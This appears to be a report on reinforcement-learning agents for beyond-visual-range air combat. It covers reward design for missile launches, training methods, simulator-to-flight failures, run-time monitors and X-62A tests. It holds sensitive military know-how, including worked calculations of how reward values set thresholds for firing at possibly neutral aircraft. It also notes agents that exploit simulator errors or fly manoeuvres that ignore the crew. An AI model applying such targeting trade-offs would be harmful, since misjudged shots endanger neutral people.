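These omissions would matter more if the index were used as a learning agent's reward, as Dantas and colleagues proposed in 2023. The agent's observations would include its own health, but its reward would have no explicit penalty for being destroyed. It might still learn to avoid destruction if being destroyed ended the fight and cut off later rewards. The effective penalty for losing the aircraft would then depend on how much of the fight remained and on the discount factor, rather than being set deliberately.

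### Learning to fire from rewards

Reinforcement learning does not train on a list of correct answers. A simulator can show that a missile missed, but not that firing it was a mistake, since the shot may have forced the red aircraft to turn away and saved the blue one.

Learning when to fire is also hard because launches are rare and cannot be undone. Scukins and colleagues made launches automatic in BVR Gym mainly to limit how much the agent had to explore. A launch there takes about two to four minutes of simulated time, and a missile fired out of range is effectively lost. Early in training, their agent did not fly close enough to trigger a launch.

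In studies of short-range combat, agents have learned to launch missiles themselves. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), which combines trial and error with examples from experts, reports hit rates of up to 100 per cent. Its agents carried only one missile in training. A hit rate alone can't show whether an agent fires at the right time, because an agent that waits until a hit is certain will rarely miss but may give its opponent time to shoot first. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) measures more of this trade-off by reporting how often the agent succeeds, how long it takes and how many missiles it uses per kill. Its reward subtracts points for every missile used and for being shot down.

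The probability that such a policy will choose to fire is easily mistaken for the probability of a hit. The policy may choose to fire with a probability of 0.9 when the shot has only a 20 per cent chance of hitting, because the shot makes red turn away. A pilot who sees only a recommendation to fire can't tell whether the shot is likely to hit or would mainly force red to turn away.

The two approaches also differ in how easily people can change the rule for firing. With a kill predictor, a commander can raise the minimum kill probability required to fire from 0.5 to 0.7 without retraining. In a policy trained on a fixed reward, the trade-off between missiles, aircraft and targets is spread across the network's weights, so changing it usually requires retraining unless the designers made the trade-off one of the policy's inputs.

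### A simplified choice between firing and waiting

The following example uses invented numbers. If blue fires now, the missile hits with a probability of 0.4. If blue waits and gets closer, the probability rises to 0.7, but red has a 0.25 probability of shooting blue down first. The reward is 1 for a hit and −L for losing the aircraft.

Firing now is worth 0.4. If blue waits, it survives to fire in 75 per cent of cases, so its overall chance of a hit is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. Waiting is therefore worth

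0.525 − 0.25L.

The two options are equal when 0.525 − 0.25L = 0.4, which gives L = 0.5. Blue should wait for the better shot if losing the aircraft is less than half as bad as a hit is good, and fire now if it is more than half as bad. The probabilities and the missile's envelope are the same in both cases.

A penalty for each missile launched raises the threshold for firing. If the penalty is c, blue loses c by firing now but only 0.75c on average by waiting, because in a quarter of cases it never fires. The threshold becomes L = 0.5 + c, so with a penalty of 0.1, blue should wait whenever L is below 0.6.

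The example leaves out a great deal. Blue gets only one shot, the early shot does not force red to defend, and blue knows all the probabilities exactly. The most serious omission is the danger after launch, when blue may have to keep flying toward red to support the missile. Suppose that blue has a 20 per cent chance of being shot down after an early launch and, if it survives the wait, a 10 per cent chance after a later one, because the later missile needs less support. Suppose also that the missile's chance of hitting stays the same even if blue is lost. Leaving out the missile cost again, firing now is worth

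0.4 − 0.2L,

and waiting is worth

0.525 − 0.25L − 0.75 × 0.1L = 0.525 − 0.325L.

These are equal at L = 1, twice the earlier threshold. If turning away is safe and has a value of zero, it beats both alternatives once L exceeds 2.

| Cost of losing the aircraft (L) | Fire now | Wait | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0 | Wait |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | Fire now |
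| 3 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0 | Leave |

If the danger after an early launch were 40 per cent instead of 20, firing now would not be the best choice at any value of L. An agent trained in a simulator that leaves out the need to support a missile can therefore learn to fire when a real aircraft should wait or leave.

### Values chosen before the flight

Published rewards imply rough values for L. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and subtracts 1,000 for defeat, which sets L at 1 in a fight between two aircraft that ends when one destroys the other. The defaults in B-ACE, 3 points for a hit and minus 5 for being hit, put L at about 1.7. These values are only a guide because other terms in both rewards also affect the agent's choices. In BVR Sim, users can change the weights in a configuration file without editing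 the training code. Sun and Tan provide a tool that displays each term of the reward separately, which a reviewer could use to see what an agent was rewarded for before anyone considered putting the policy in an aircraft.

The designer who sets the values of the aircraft, the missile and a mistaken shot therefore shapes the decision to fire before any flight. In the example, changing one number was enough to switch the decision from waiting to firing and from firing to retreating. Setting these values is not an engagement decision, because the designer has no particular target in view. The values also don't fully determine what the agent will do, since training may fail to find the best policy and the simulator may be wrong.

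For a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft with the same missiles and the same software for predicting kills, an air force might set L at 3 for the crewed aircraft, because a pilot could die, and at 0.25 for a cheap uncrewed one. In the example with danger after launch, the crewed aircraft leaves, while the uncrewed one keeps closing on red and accepts a 25 per cent chance of being shot down before it fires. Removing the pilot therefore changes how the aircraft should fight, even if the designers change nothing else. It could also help with identification, because an aircraft that can wait longer before firing has more time to find out what it is approaching. The agent will use that time for identification only if its reward favours doing so.

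A reward with no penalty for hitting a neutral aircraft gives it very little reason. Suppose that destroying an enemy is worth 1, destroying a neutral aircraft is worth 0, a missile costs 0.1 and a shot hits with a probability of 0.4. If q is the probability that the contact is an enemy, and there is no danger to blue, firing is worth more than holding fire when

0.4q − 0.1 > 0,

which means when q is greater than 0.25. The agent should fire at a contact that is almost three times as likely to be neutral as hostile. Its only reason to hold back is the price of the missile, and if missiles were free it should fire at any contact with the slightest chance of being an enemy.

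If the designers subtract 9 for destroying a neutral aircraft, the same ratio of penalty to reward as in the previous section's example, the agent should fire only when q is greater than 0.925. A valuable enough target can still outweigh this penalty. If an enemy aircraft were worth 5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.66, and the agent should fire even with a one-in-three chance that the contact is neutral. A separate rule that blocks every shot below a fixed level of certainty would apply whatever the target was worth, but someone would still have to choose the level.

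## Learned manoeuvre and team tactics

An agent in a BVR fight fires only a few times, but it chooses a heading, height and speed at every step. Those choices determine which shots become possible and how dangerous it is not to take them. Some researchers train a single policy to do everything. Others divide the fight into tasks, train against progressively harder opponents or train several aircraft as a team. Recent studies often combine these methods.

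### A single policy trained with PPO

PPO trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic. The critic estimates V, the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward. After each action, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic estimates the value of the present situation at 1.0. Blue fires, which carries a penalty of 0.1, and the critic estimates the value of the next situation, with a missile in flight, at 1.4. With γ = 0.99, δ is −0.1 + 1.386 − 1.0 = 0.286. The positive δ means that firing turned out better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely in similar situations, even though the missile is still half a minute from red. The critic therefore helps with the long delay between a shot and its result. But its estimates are learned from earlier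 fights, and until some of those have ended in hits, there is no basis for the 1.4.

PPO adds up several successive values of δ, with decreasing weights, to get the advantage A of an action. It then adjusts the policy to increase the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If the policy used to fire with a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2, PPO gains nothing from this action by raising the probability above 0.12, even after a lucky hit.

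In *Proximal Policy Optimization Applied to the Beyond Visual Range Air Combat Maneuvering*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Joseph (2025) used PPO to train an agent for two-against-two air combat in AFSIM, a military simulator. The agent set throttle, pitch, roll and yaw itself. It was trained in phases, learning to fly stably, to use its weapons and then to fight. Joseph reports that it learned to balance firing missiles with evading them. The abstract is evidence that PPO can produce this behaviour, but it gives no win rate and does not describe the opposing pair, so it does not show how well the agent fights.

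### Dividing the fight into tasks

In a hierarchy, a high-level policy picks a task, such as evading a missile, and a lower-level policy carries it out. Researchers call such a task an option and define it by the situations in which it may start, the policy that carries it out and the condition that ends it. A hierarchy makes it easier to tell which choice led to a hit because it involves fewer choices. A high-level policy that picks a task every ten seconds makes three choices during a 30-second missile flight, instead of the 75 in the earlier example.

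In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) studied how an aircraft can evade a missile that the crew detects late, only 5 to 15 km away. They trained three policies with PPO and used fixed rules to switch between them. When the missile is more than 8 km away, one policy turns the aircraft away from it if it is more than 30 degrees off the aircraft's tail, and another accelerates the aircraft away if it is within 30 degrees. Within 8 km, the third policy banks steeply and turns hard. If the timing is right, the missile can't turn hard enough to follow.

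When Niu and his co-authors let the hard-turn policy take over with the missile 12 km away, the aircraft escaped less often than when the policy took over at 8 km. The policy had begun its turn too early, so the aircraft was already banked at about 85 degrees when the missile came within 8 km. The researchers therefore trained the other two policies to hand over the aircraft with its wings roughly level.

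In tests, a simulated F-16 escaped 80.89 per cent of the missiles, and 85.06 per cent of those it detected beyond 8 km. The missiles flew at a constant speed of between 800 and 1,400 metres per second, could turn at 40 to 50 g and destroyed the aircraft if they came within 10 metres. Their constant speed makes them harder to evade than missiles that coast. Other assumptions favour the aircraft. The agent receives the missile's position and velocity, which BVR Gym does not provide. Each test also ended after 25 seconds, a limit based on how long a missile can operate. In that time, a missile flying at 800 metres per second gains only 10 km on an aircraft already flying away at 400 metres per second, so an aircraft that detects the missile at 15 km can survive the test by flying straight on.

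Missile evasion involves one threat, but the number of aircraft and missiles in a larger fight keeps changing, and an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length. Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro (2025), in *Enhancing BVR Air Combat Agent Development With Attention-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a layer of tasks and a technique called attention. As Pierron and Lahire describe the method, a module of human-written rules proposes candidate manoeuvres, and a network estimates the value of each. Attention gives every item in a list a score s and turns the scores into weights:

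wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The weights add up to 1, however long the list is. For example, two items with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network then uses the weighted sum of the items' data, so the items that matter most at that moment can have the most influence.

Kuroswiski and his co-authors tested the method in BVR fights with one agent and with several, against opponents with different tactics. They report that it learned more efficiently and fought better than the common algorithms PPO, DDPG and SAC. That comparison alone does not show how much of the improvement came from the human-written tasks and how much from attention. The tasks also give the people who wrote them some control over the agent's behaviour, because the network can choose only among manoeuvres that the rules propose.

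The most detailed results for a learned high-level policy come from close combat. Selmonaj and colleagues studied a commander that assigns aircraft to fight or escape in two dimensions, and they argue that flying one aircraft and planning for a team require different training. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) moves the approach to a three-dimensional simulator with two types of aircraft, the F-16 and the slower A-4. The commander tells each aircraft to engage (get behind an enemy), attack (destroy it) or defend. The aircraft carry only cannons with a range of 3.5 km, and the researchers leave long-range weapons to later work.

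In 1,000 fights at each team size, the hierarchical agents won 90 per cent with teams of three, 87 per cent with teams of five and 83 per cent with teams of ten. Their opponents had the same kinds of trained flying skills but chose among them with fixed probabilities, so these results mainly measure how much it helps to choose the right task. The researchers also trained agents without a hierarchy, which won none of their fights. But those agents had a simpler network and fought strong opponents from the start, so the lack of a hierarchy may not be the only reason they lost.

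### Opponents that get harder

Staged training, also called curriculum learning, gives an untrained agent easier tasks first, so that it scores some hits to learn from. In the cannon study, the first opponents flew toward random points, and later ones flew toward the agent and fired. The agent then fought itself. In the final stage, called league play, it faced a random mixture of policies from the self-play stage.

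League play helps prevent agents from cycling between tactics in self-play. Suppose one policy fires early and turns away, which defeats an opponent that charges straight in. A patient opponent may defeat the early shooter by staying out of reach until the shooter runs out of missiles, and the charging policy may in turn defeat the patient one. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these tactics indefinitely, each time forgetting how to beat one it met earlier. League play trains the agent against a mixture of opponents, so it has to handle all three tactics.

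After league play, the F-16 attack policy won 64 per cent of its duels against its own earlier version and lost 15 per cent. The A-4 policy won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent. These duels are a weak test of whether league play prepares an agent for unfamiliar opponents, because the agents had already trained against the earlier versions.

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes a training method that adjusts the difficulty of the opponents. The agents fight two against two in BVR combat, in an area of 200 by 100 km, with four missiles per aircraft. Their opponents come from a pool of up to 50 policies. Each opponent's difficulty is its win rate against a fixed script, and training favours opponents close to a target difficulty. The target rises by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.8, whenever the agents beat the script in more than half their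 fights. To find tactics that small adjustments would miss, the researchers create five altered copies of the policy every 20 fights and blend the best copy into the policy if it does clearly better.

The agents' win rate settled at about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 training fights. A version trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty also reached a high win rate, but the researchers attribute this mostly to overfitting, meaning the agents had learned to beat one strategy. A rising win rate during training can therefore reflect either better tactics or a narrow set of opponents.

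*An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with imitation learning. In imitation learning, an agent copies examples of good behaviour before or while it learns by trial and error, so it starts with something better than random flying. The paper's agent, developed mainly at China's Air Force Engineering University, chooses among five commands: search, lock on, attack, evade and disengage. It also sets the details of each command, such as the radar or missile launch settings.

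Lv and colleagues tested their agent against ten scripted opponents. Three scripts favour attack, for instance by opening with two missiles at once, four balance attack with defence, and three favour defence by patrolling at a distance or repeatedly turning away. The team reports that the agent learned faster and won more often than conventional deep reinforcement learning. Ten scripts are a better test than one, but the same team wrote them all using a shared framework of rules, so the agent might still do poorly against an opponent with quite different habits. Wang, Ru and colleagues, in *Advancing Autonomous BVR Air Combat*, also use demonstrations, and they add assigned roles for agents and the reuse of earlier strategies.

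In a separate robustness study, Kuroswiski and his co-authors similarly found that agents became robust only if they trained against enemies whose tactics varied.

### Teams that train on shared information

When two blue aircraft learn at the same time, each has to adapt to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. If blue 1 learns to rely on blue 2 to guard its retreat, and blue 2 then learns to attack instead, blue 1's tactic stops working. Credit is also hard to assign. If both aircraft receive 3 points for every hit, the algorithm rewards even an aircraft that contributed nothing.

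A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives information about the whole fight, including both blue aircraft and things that neither can observe, while the policy that flies each aircraft receives only that aircraft's own observations. The critic is not needed after training. This addresses a central difficulty of BVR combat, because learning can use the simulator's complete information without assuming that a pilot would have it.

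The 2026 study of two-against-two combat uses a version of PPO built this way, called MAPPO. Both aircraft share one policy, which learns from the experience of each. Each aircraft observes only the nearest enemy and the nearest incoming missile. Sharing a policy speeds up training, but if the policy misjudges a certain kind of shot, every aircraft using it will make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

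Another approach, QMIX, combines a separate value for each aircraft into a value for the team. It assumes that raising one aircraft's value never lowers the team's, so if each aircraft picks its own best action, the result is also best for the team. Missile combat can violate this assumption because one aircraft's best action may depend on what another does. Suppose one missile is certain to destroy red, destroying red earns 3 points and each missile fired subtracts 1. The pair earns 2 points if one aircraft fires, 1 if both fire and 0 if neither does. Blue 1 should therefore fire only if blue 2 does not. Unless the aircraft's observations indicate which of them should fire, QMIX may have both fire or neither.

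Radio contact could solve this problem, but Pierron and Lahire note that many studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team. Those studies therefore do not show how well the agents would coordinate if an enemy jammed the link.

### Why win rates from different papers cannot be compared

| Study | Fight | Opponent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | One F-16 evading one missile | Missile using proportional navigation | 81% escapes |
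| Selmonaj and colleagues | 3 against 3 up to 10 against 10, cannons only | Trained policies chosen with fixed probabilities | 90% to 83% wins |
| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | 2 against 2, BVR | Pool of increasing difficulty | About 90% wins in training |
| Lv and colleagues | BVR | Ten scripts | More wins than conventional methods |
| Kuroswiski and colleagues | BVR, one or several agents | Varied tactics | Better than PPO, DDPG and SAC |
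| Joseph | 2 against 2, BVR | Not described in the abstract | Balance of firing and evasion |

An agent's win rate depends on its opponent. An agent that fights an exact copy of itself from equal starting positions wins as often as it loses, however good it is, while a mediocre agent can win 95 per cent of its fights against a target that only flies straight.

The simulated physics also differs. Diving into denser air slows a pursuing missile in BVR Gym, but it would not slow the constant-speed missiles in the evasion study. The ten BVR studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate use at least five simulators, and their agents' knowledge of the enemy ranges from complete to only what a modelled radar detects.

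The 2026 study and the cannon study define a win differently. If a fight between two pairs runs out of time with two blue aircraft and one red still flying, the 2026 study counts it as a win for blue. The same fight would be a draw in the cannon study, where a team has to destroy every opponent to win.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the competing methods face the same conditions, but small differences can still be due to chance. In the cannon study, one training algorithm won 90 per cent of the fights between teams of three and another won 88 per cent. With 1,000 fights each, two equally good algorithms could easily differ by that much. The difference of 5 percentage points among teams of five is much less likely to be due to chance.

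### When steering decides the shot

If armed forces let a machine fly the aircraft and leave every lethal decision to a human, the machine can still influence those decisions. An agent without a fire command can't make the engagement decision itself, but the pilot's decision depends partly on where the agent has taken the aircraft.

Suppose an agent steers blue and a human pilot decides when to fire. In the previous section's example with danger after launch, a hit is worth 1 and losing a crewed aircraft is worth −3 (L = 3), which makes a long-range shot worth −0.2. Turning away is worth 0, so the pilot should prefer to turn away.

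The agent keeps closing instead, and blue is soon inside red's no-escape range. Suppose red has a 60 per cent chance of shooting blue down if blue turns away now without firing. If blue fires, red has to defend itself, which cuts that chance to 20 per cent, and blue's shot has a 60 per cent chance of hitting. Turning away is now worth −1.8 and firing is worth 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but the agent has removed the option the pilot would have chosen.

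The effect is more serious if the pilot isn't sure that the contact is an enemy. Let q be the probability that it is, and let hitting a neutral aircraft have a value of −9, as before. Assume that a neutral aircraft poses no danger to blue. At close range, the expected value is then −5.4(1 − q) for firing and −1.8q for turning away, so firing is better when q is greater than 0.75. At long range, firing would not have been justified even if the pilot had been certain that the contact was an enemy.

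| Aircraft | Certainty needed to fire at long range | Certainty needed after the agent has closed in |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed, L = 3 | Never worth firing | 75% |
| Uncrewed, L = 0.25 | 91% | 89% |

Of the four decisions in an engagement, the agent took over only the choice of when to leave. It never selected a weapon or a target, but it still changed the decision to fire by making a shot at a possibly neutral aircraft look reasonable. The effect almost disappears in this example if the aircraft is cheap and uncrewed, because a human who refuses to fire risks only a machine. It would return if the uncrewed aircraft were protecting a crewed one.

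The invented numbers don't show how often this would happen, but published rewards could encourage it. In the reward that Lv and colleagues use, shooting down the opponent earns 50 points, being shot down costs 50, a draw costs 20 and each missile costs 5. Leaving the other terms aside, suppose a fight takes one missile and blue wins it with probability p. Fighting is better than a draw when

50p − 50(1 − p) − 5 > −20,

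which means when p is greater than 0.35. An agent trained this way should prefer a fight that it will probably lose to a safe retreat that ends in a draw. The 2026 study of two against two gives its agents a small reward at every step for pointing at the enemy and being close to it. Both sets of agents can fire for themselves, so their training gives them no reason to preserve a way out for a human who might refuse. If engineers removed the fire command and gave it to a pilot, the policy would still fly as if the shot were always available.

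Some agents that only steer do not create this pressure. The evasion policies of Niu and colleagues, for example, take over after someone has fired at the aircraft, and their only purpose is to escape. Human pilots also fly into positions where they have to shoot, but a pilot who chose the approach had a chance to turn back earlier. A pilot who only approves shots may not notice that this chance has passed.

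Designers could keep that chance open by requiring a human's consent before the aircraft passes the last point from which it can leave safely. The scripts of Lv and colleagues already include such a point, a "minimum abort range" of 30 km, while their attacks begin at 80 km. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second would cover the 50 km in between in about 83 seconds. The pilot would have that long to decide whether to continue, but at a greater distance, where it may be harder to tell whether the contact is an enemy.

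## From simulation to flight: failures and tests

The win rates of agents in BVR Gym, B-ACE and similar programs come from simulated fights. A real aircraft faces different physics, worse sensor data and opponents that no researcher scripted, so a policy that wins in training may lose in the air. AI agents have steered real jets in tests since December 2022, and two types of uncrewed US aircraft fired real missiles in 2026. Each test covered only part of an engagement, and most of the published accounts leave out how the agents learned.

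### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

Training raises a policy's average score in the simulator. It also raises the policy's average score in real fights if the simulator is accurate enough, but this cannot be checked during training because there is no data from real fights.

A policy usually performs better in simulation than in flight. Suppose that ten evasive manoeuvres would each save a real aircraft half the time, and that the simulator's estimates vary randomly around that rate, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top-rated manoeuvre will score about 58 per cent on average, although it is no better than the other nine. With 1,000 manoeuvres, the top score rises to about 66 per cent. Training favours whatever scores highest, so a longer search makes the agent more likely to settle on something that works only because of a simulator error.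 For example, if a simulated seeker lost every target flying at right angles to it, the agent would learn to rely on a turn that a real seeker might follow.

An average score can also hide a weakness against one kind of opponent. In a hypothetical case, an agent wins 95 per cent of its fights against one tactic and 10 per cent against another. If its training opponents use the second tactic in only 2 fights out of 100, and the first in the rest, its win rate in training is about 93 per cent. An enemy who discovers the second tactic will use it every time, and the agent's win rate will fall to 10 per cent.

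The reward may omit something its designers did not think of. In 2025, a US Air Force project called Have Remy trained agents to evade missiles and then flew them in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Aerospace America reports that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The crew floated out of their seats, and the aircraft went into a dive. This may have been a good way to escape a missile, but a reward based only on escaping does not account for the effect on the crew. Designers can penalise such a manoeuvre, but usually only after they have seen it.

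Sensor noise causes a different kind of failure. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that flight tests typically give the agent simulated sensor data, because real data are noisy, incomplete and often ambiguous. If each radar fix has a typical error of 50 metres and the fixes come one second apart, a speed calculated from two of them has a typical error of √2 × 50 ≈ 71 metres per second. Using fixes ten seconds apart reduces this to 7 metres per second, but if red turned five seconds ago, half of that interval covers its old course. Tracking software therefore has to trade noise against delay. An agent trained on exact velocities has learned to react to a turn at once, but the turn will appear late in a real track.

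Agents can fail even when moved from one simulator to another. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, warns that most agents trained for air combat would fail in environments slightly different from the one they learned in. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, list transferring agents from their learning environment to military simulation systems as a separate challenge. They call for common standards and more work on BVR combat.

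### One policy in five aircraft

Sun and Tan measured one such change in BVR Sim. They trained a policy only on the F-16 and then had it fly four other fighters, without further training, against a fixed, rule-based opponent. The flight controller, which carries out the policy's commands, used settings made for the aircraft being flown in one condition and kept its F-16 settings in the other.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with F-16 settings | Wins for a rule-based baseline |
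|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 8.8% |

On the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy won an average of 45.5 per cent of its fights with adapted controllers and 13.2 per cent without them. Fights can also end in a draw, so a 45.5 per cent win rate does not mean that the policy lost more often than it won. The rule-based baseline averaged 17.1 per cent on the same aircraft, so the learned policy needed adapted controllers to beat the rules it was meant to improve on. The two conditions are identical for the F-16, so the 0.3-point difference between its results shows how much win rates can vary by chance over 960 fights.

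With the F-22, the same network won 80 per cent of its fights under one set of controller settings and none under the other, so a policy can fail completely even when its tactics have not changed. The 80 per cent does not prove that the network had better tactics, because the baseline also got its best result with the F-22.

A second policy, trained on all five aircraft, averaged 55.3 per cent across them, against 47.0 for the F-16 policy. It also did better in the F-16, with 65.9 per cent. Variety in training seems to have helped, but Sun and Tan could recover only aggregate results and make no claim about which training method is better. The experiment also kept the opponent and the simulator the same, whereas a real flight changes both the opponent and the conditions the simulator simplifies. Sun and Tan acknowledge that BVR Sim uses simplified public data for radars and missiles and only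 partly models weather, communications and electronic warfare.

### Looking for errors in DARPA's AIR agents

DARPA's programme for learned BVR combat is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (Li and Castor, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in support of the programme, examines simulated two-against-two fights flown by autonomous agents. Li and Castor trained four kinds of model on 53 measurements, including distance, altitude, speed and missiles left, and tested whether the models could predict the winner, spot tactical errors and recognise new game plans.

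One minute into a fight, a recurrent network correctly predicted the winner in 87.8 per cent of runs. A method based on decision trees reached 91.7 per cent overall and 84.7 per cent after seven minutes. These percentages measure the accuracy of the predictions, not how often the agents made mistakes. High accuracy is also easy to reach if the same side nearly always wins.

If the sides were evenly matched, the result suggests that the first minute largely decides the fight, before most missiles could arrive, so a reviewer looking for an agent's mistakes should start with the approach. A similar predictor on board could warn a human early enough to turn the aircraft back, if it worked on real tracks as well as simulator data. Li and Castor leave varying rules of engagement and acceptable levels of risk to later work.

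### What a run of successful tests can prove

If an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts by the X-62A, but not how many attempts failed. Even if none failed, 27 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent's failure rate is below about 10.5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

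Those figures hold only for the conditions in the test. An enemy chooses when and how to fight, and has good reason to choose conditions the testers missed.

They also assume that the software stays the same. Lockheed Martin (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 flights of the X-62A. Frequent changes are normal in development, but an early version passing a test is weaker evidence that a later one would. Engineers can repeat thousands of tests in simulation after every change, but those tests again measure J_sim.

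Have Remy combined the two kinds of test. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. If the aircraft's drag and control delay vary from fight to fight, for example, the agent can't rely on one exact value of either. Flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that the hope is for real conditions to fall within the range covered in training. If they fall outside it, randomisation offers much less protection. But a range wide enough to be safe may make the agent overcautious, because the same policy has to work in both the best and worst cases.

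The best agents moved up through more realistic simulators, and at least five were tested on the real aircraft in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. According to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the threat was a simulated surface-to-air missile. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

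Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". It also describes software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Comparing the two is probably the best use of a small number of flights. A hundred flights can't establish a low failure rate, but they can show where the simulator is wrong, so that engineers can correct it and repeat the simulated tests. The participants told Aerospace America that the transfer had worked. They did not aim for a perfect escape rate, since some missiles were impossible to evade.

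### Limits that the agent cannot override

Engineers can also restrict an agent with a separate program, called a run-time monitor. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the aircraft's controls and replaces any that would break a fixed limit. It can be short enough for engineers to check line by line, which is impossible with a neural network's weights.

An altitude limit shows how this works. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second and needs 8 seconds to pull out, with its rate of descent falling steadily to zero. It will lose 800 metres in the pull-out, so to keep it above 1,500 metres, the monitor has to take over at 2,300 metres or higher, whatever the agent commands. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the altimeter and of the 8-second estimate. If the monitor takes over at 2,300 metres and the pull-out takes 10 seconds, the aircraft sinks 200 metres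 below the limit.

The Test Pilot School tried rules of this kind on the X-62A in April 2026, in a programme called Have Holidays. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an official Air Force account, Kohler writes that the rules prevent autonomous vehicles from violating operational limits set by users. He does not list the limits or give results.

A hard altitude limit that protects an aircraft from crashing may also block its best escape from a missile, since aircraft often dive to evade one. If the agent trained without the monitor, it may keep choosing dives that the monitor interrupts halfway. Training with the monitor avoids this, but any change to the limits then requires retesting the policy.

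A weapons monitor could block every launch that lacks an operator's command, falls outside a marked area or targets a track without a "hostile" label. A computer can check all three conditions, but it can't tell from the label whether the aircraft really is hostile. A monitor that works perfectly would therefore still allow a shot at an airliner mislabelled "hostile".

### From dogfights to intercepts with live sensors

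*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), agents from AFRL and from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) flew the X-62A in 12 tests. In 2023, an ACE agent flew the X-62A in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, presents these flights as the start of a machine-learning era in aerospace.

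The agent in the dogfight did not have to find its opponent because the two aircraft exchanged data directly throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. An enemy would not transmit its position, so the dogfight tested how well the agent flew but not the sensing that a BVR fight depends on.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes tests closer to BVR combat. With the University of Iowa, the company put an agent in control of an L-29 jet trainer, using heading, speed and altitude commands like those in BVR Sim. The agent flew eight test cases per flight against a virtual opponent, including supporting its own missile and defeating an incoming one. The company claims a "clean" transfer from simulation. Tom Schnell, a professor at the university, said the system did even better in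 flight than in simulation, which also means that the simulator did not predict its performance exactly.

In April 2026, an agent used data from the X-62A's own sensor to steer it into position to intercept a real aircraft, a T-38 jet trainer. It did this 27 times in eight flights, with a safety pilot on board. The programme, called Have Heat, used the Legion Pod, whose infrared search and track sensor detects other aircraft by their heat. The sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target, is not affected by radio jamming, and is useful against stealth aircraft, which are hard to find by radar.

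In Have Heat, unlike in the dogfight, the agent had to act on real, noisy measurements of an aircraft that was not sending it data. But the testers knew that the target was a T-38, so the flights did not test identification. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin describes a missile launch, real or simulated. Both have an interest in the programme's success, and the detailed press reports rely mainly on their statements.

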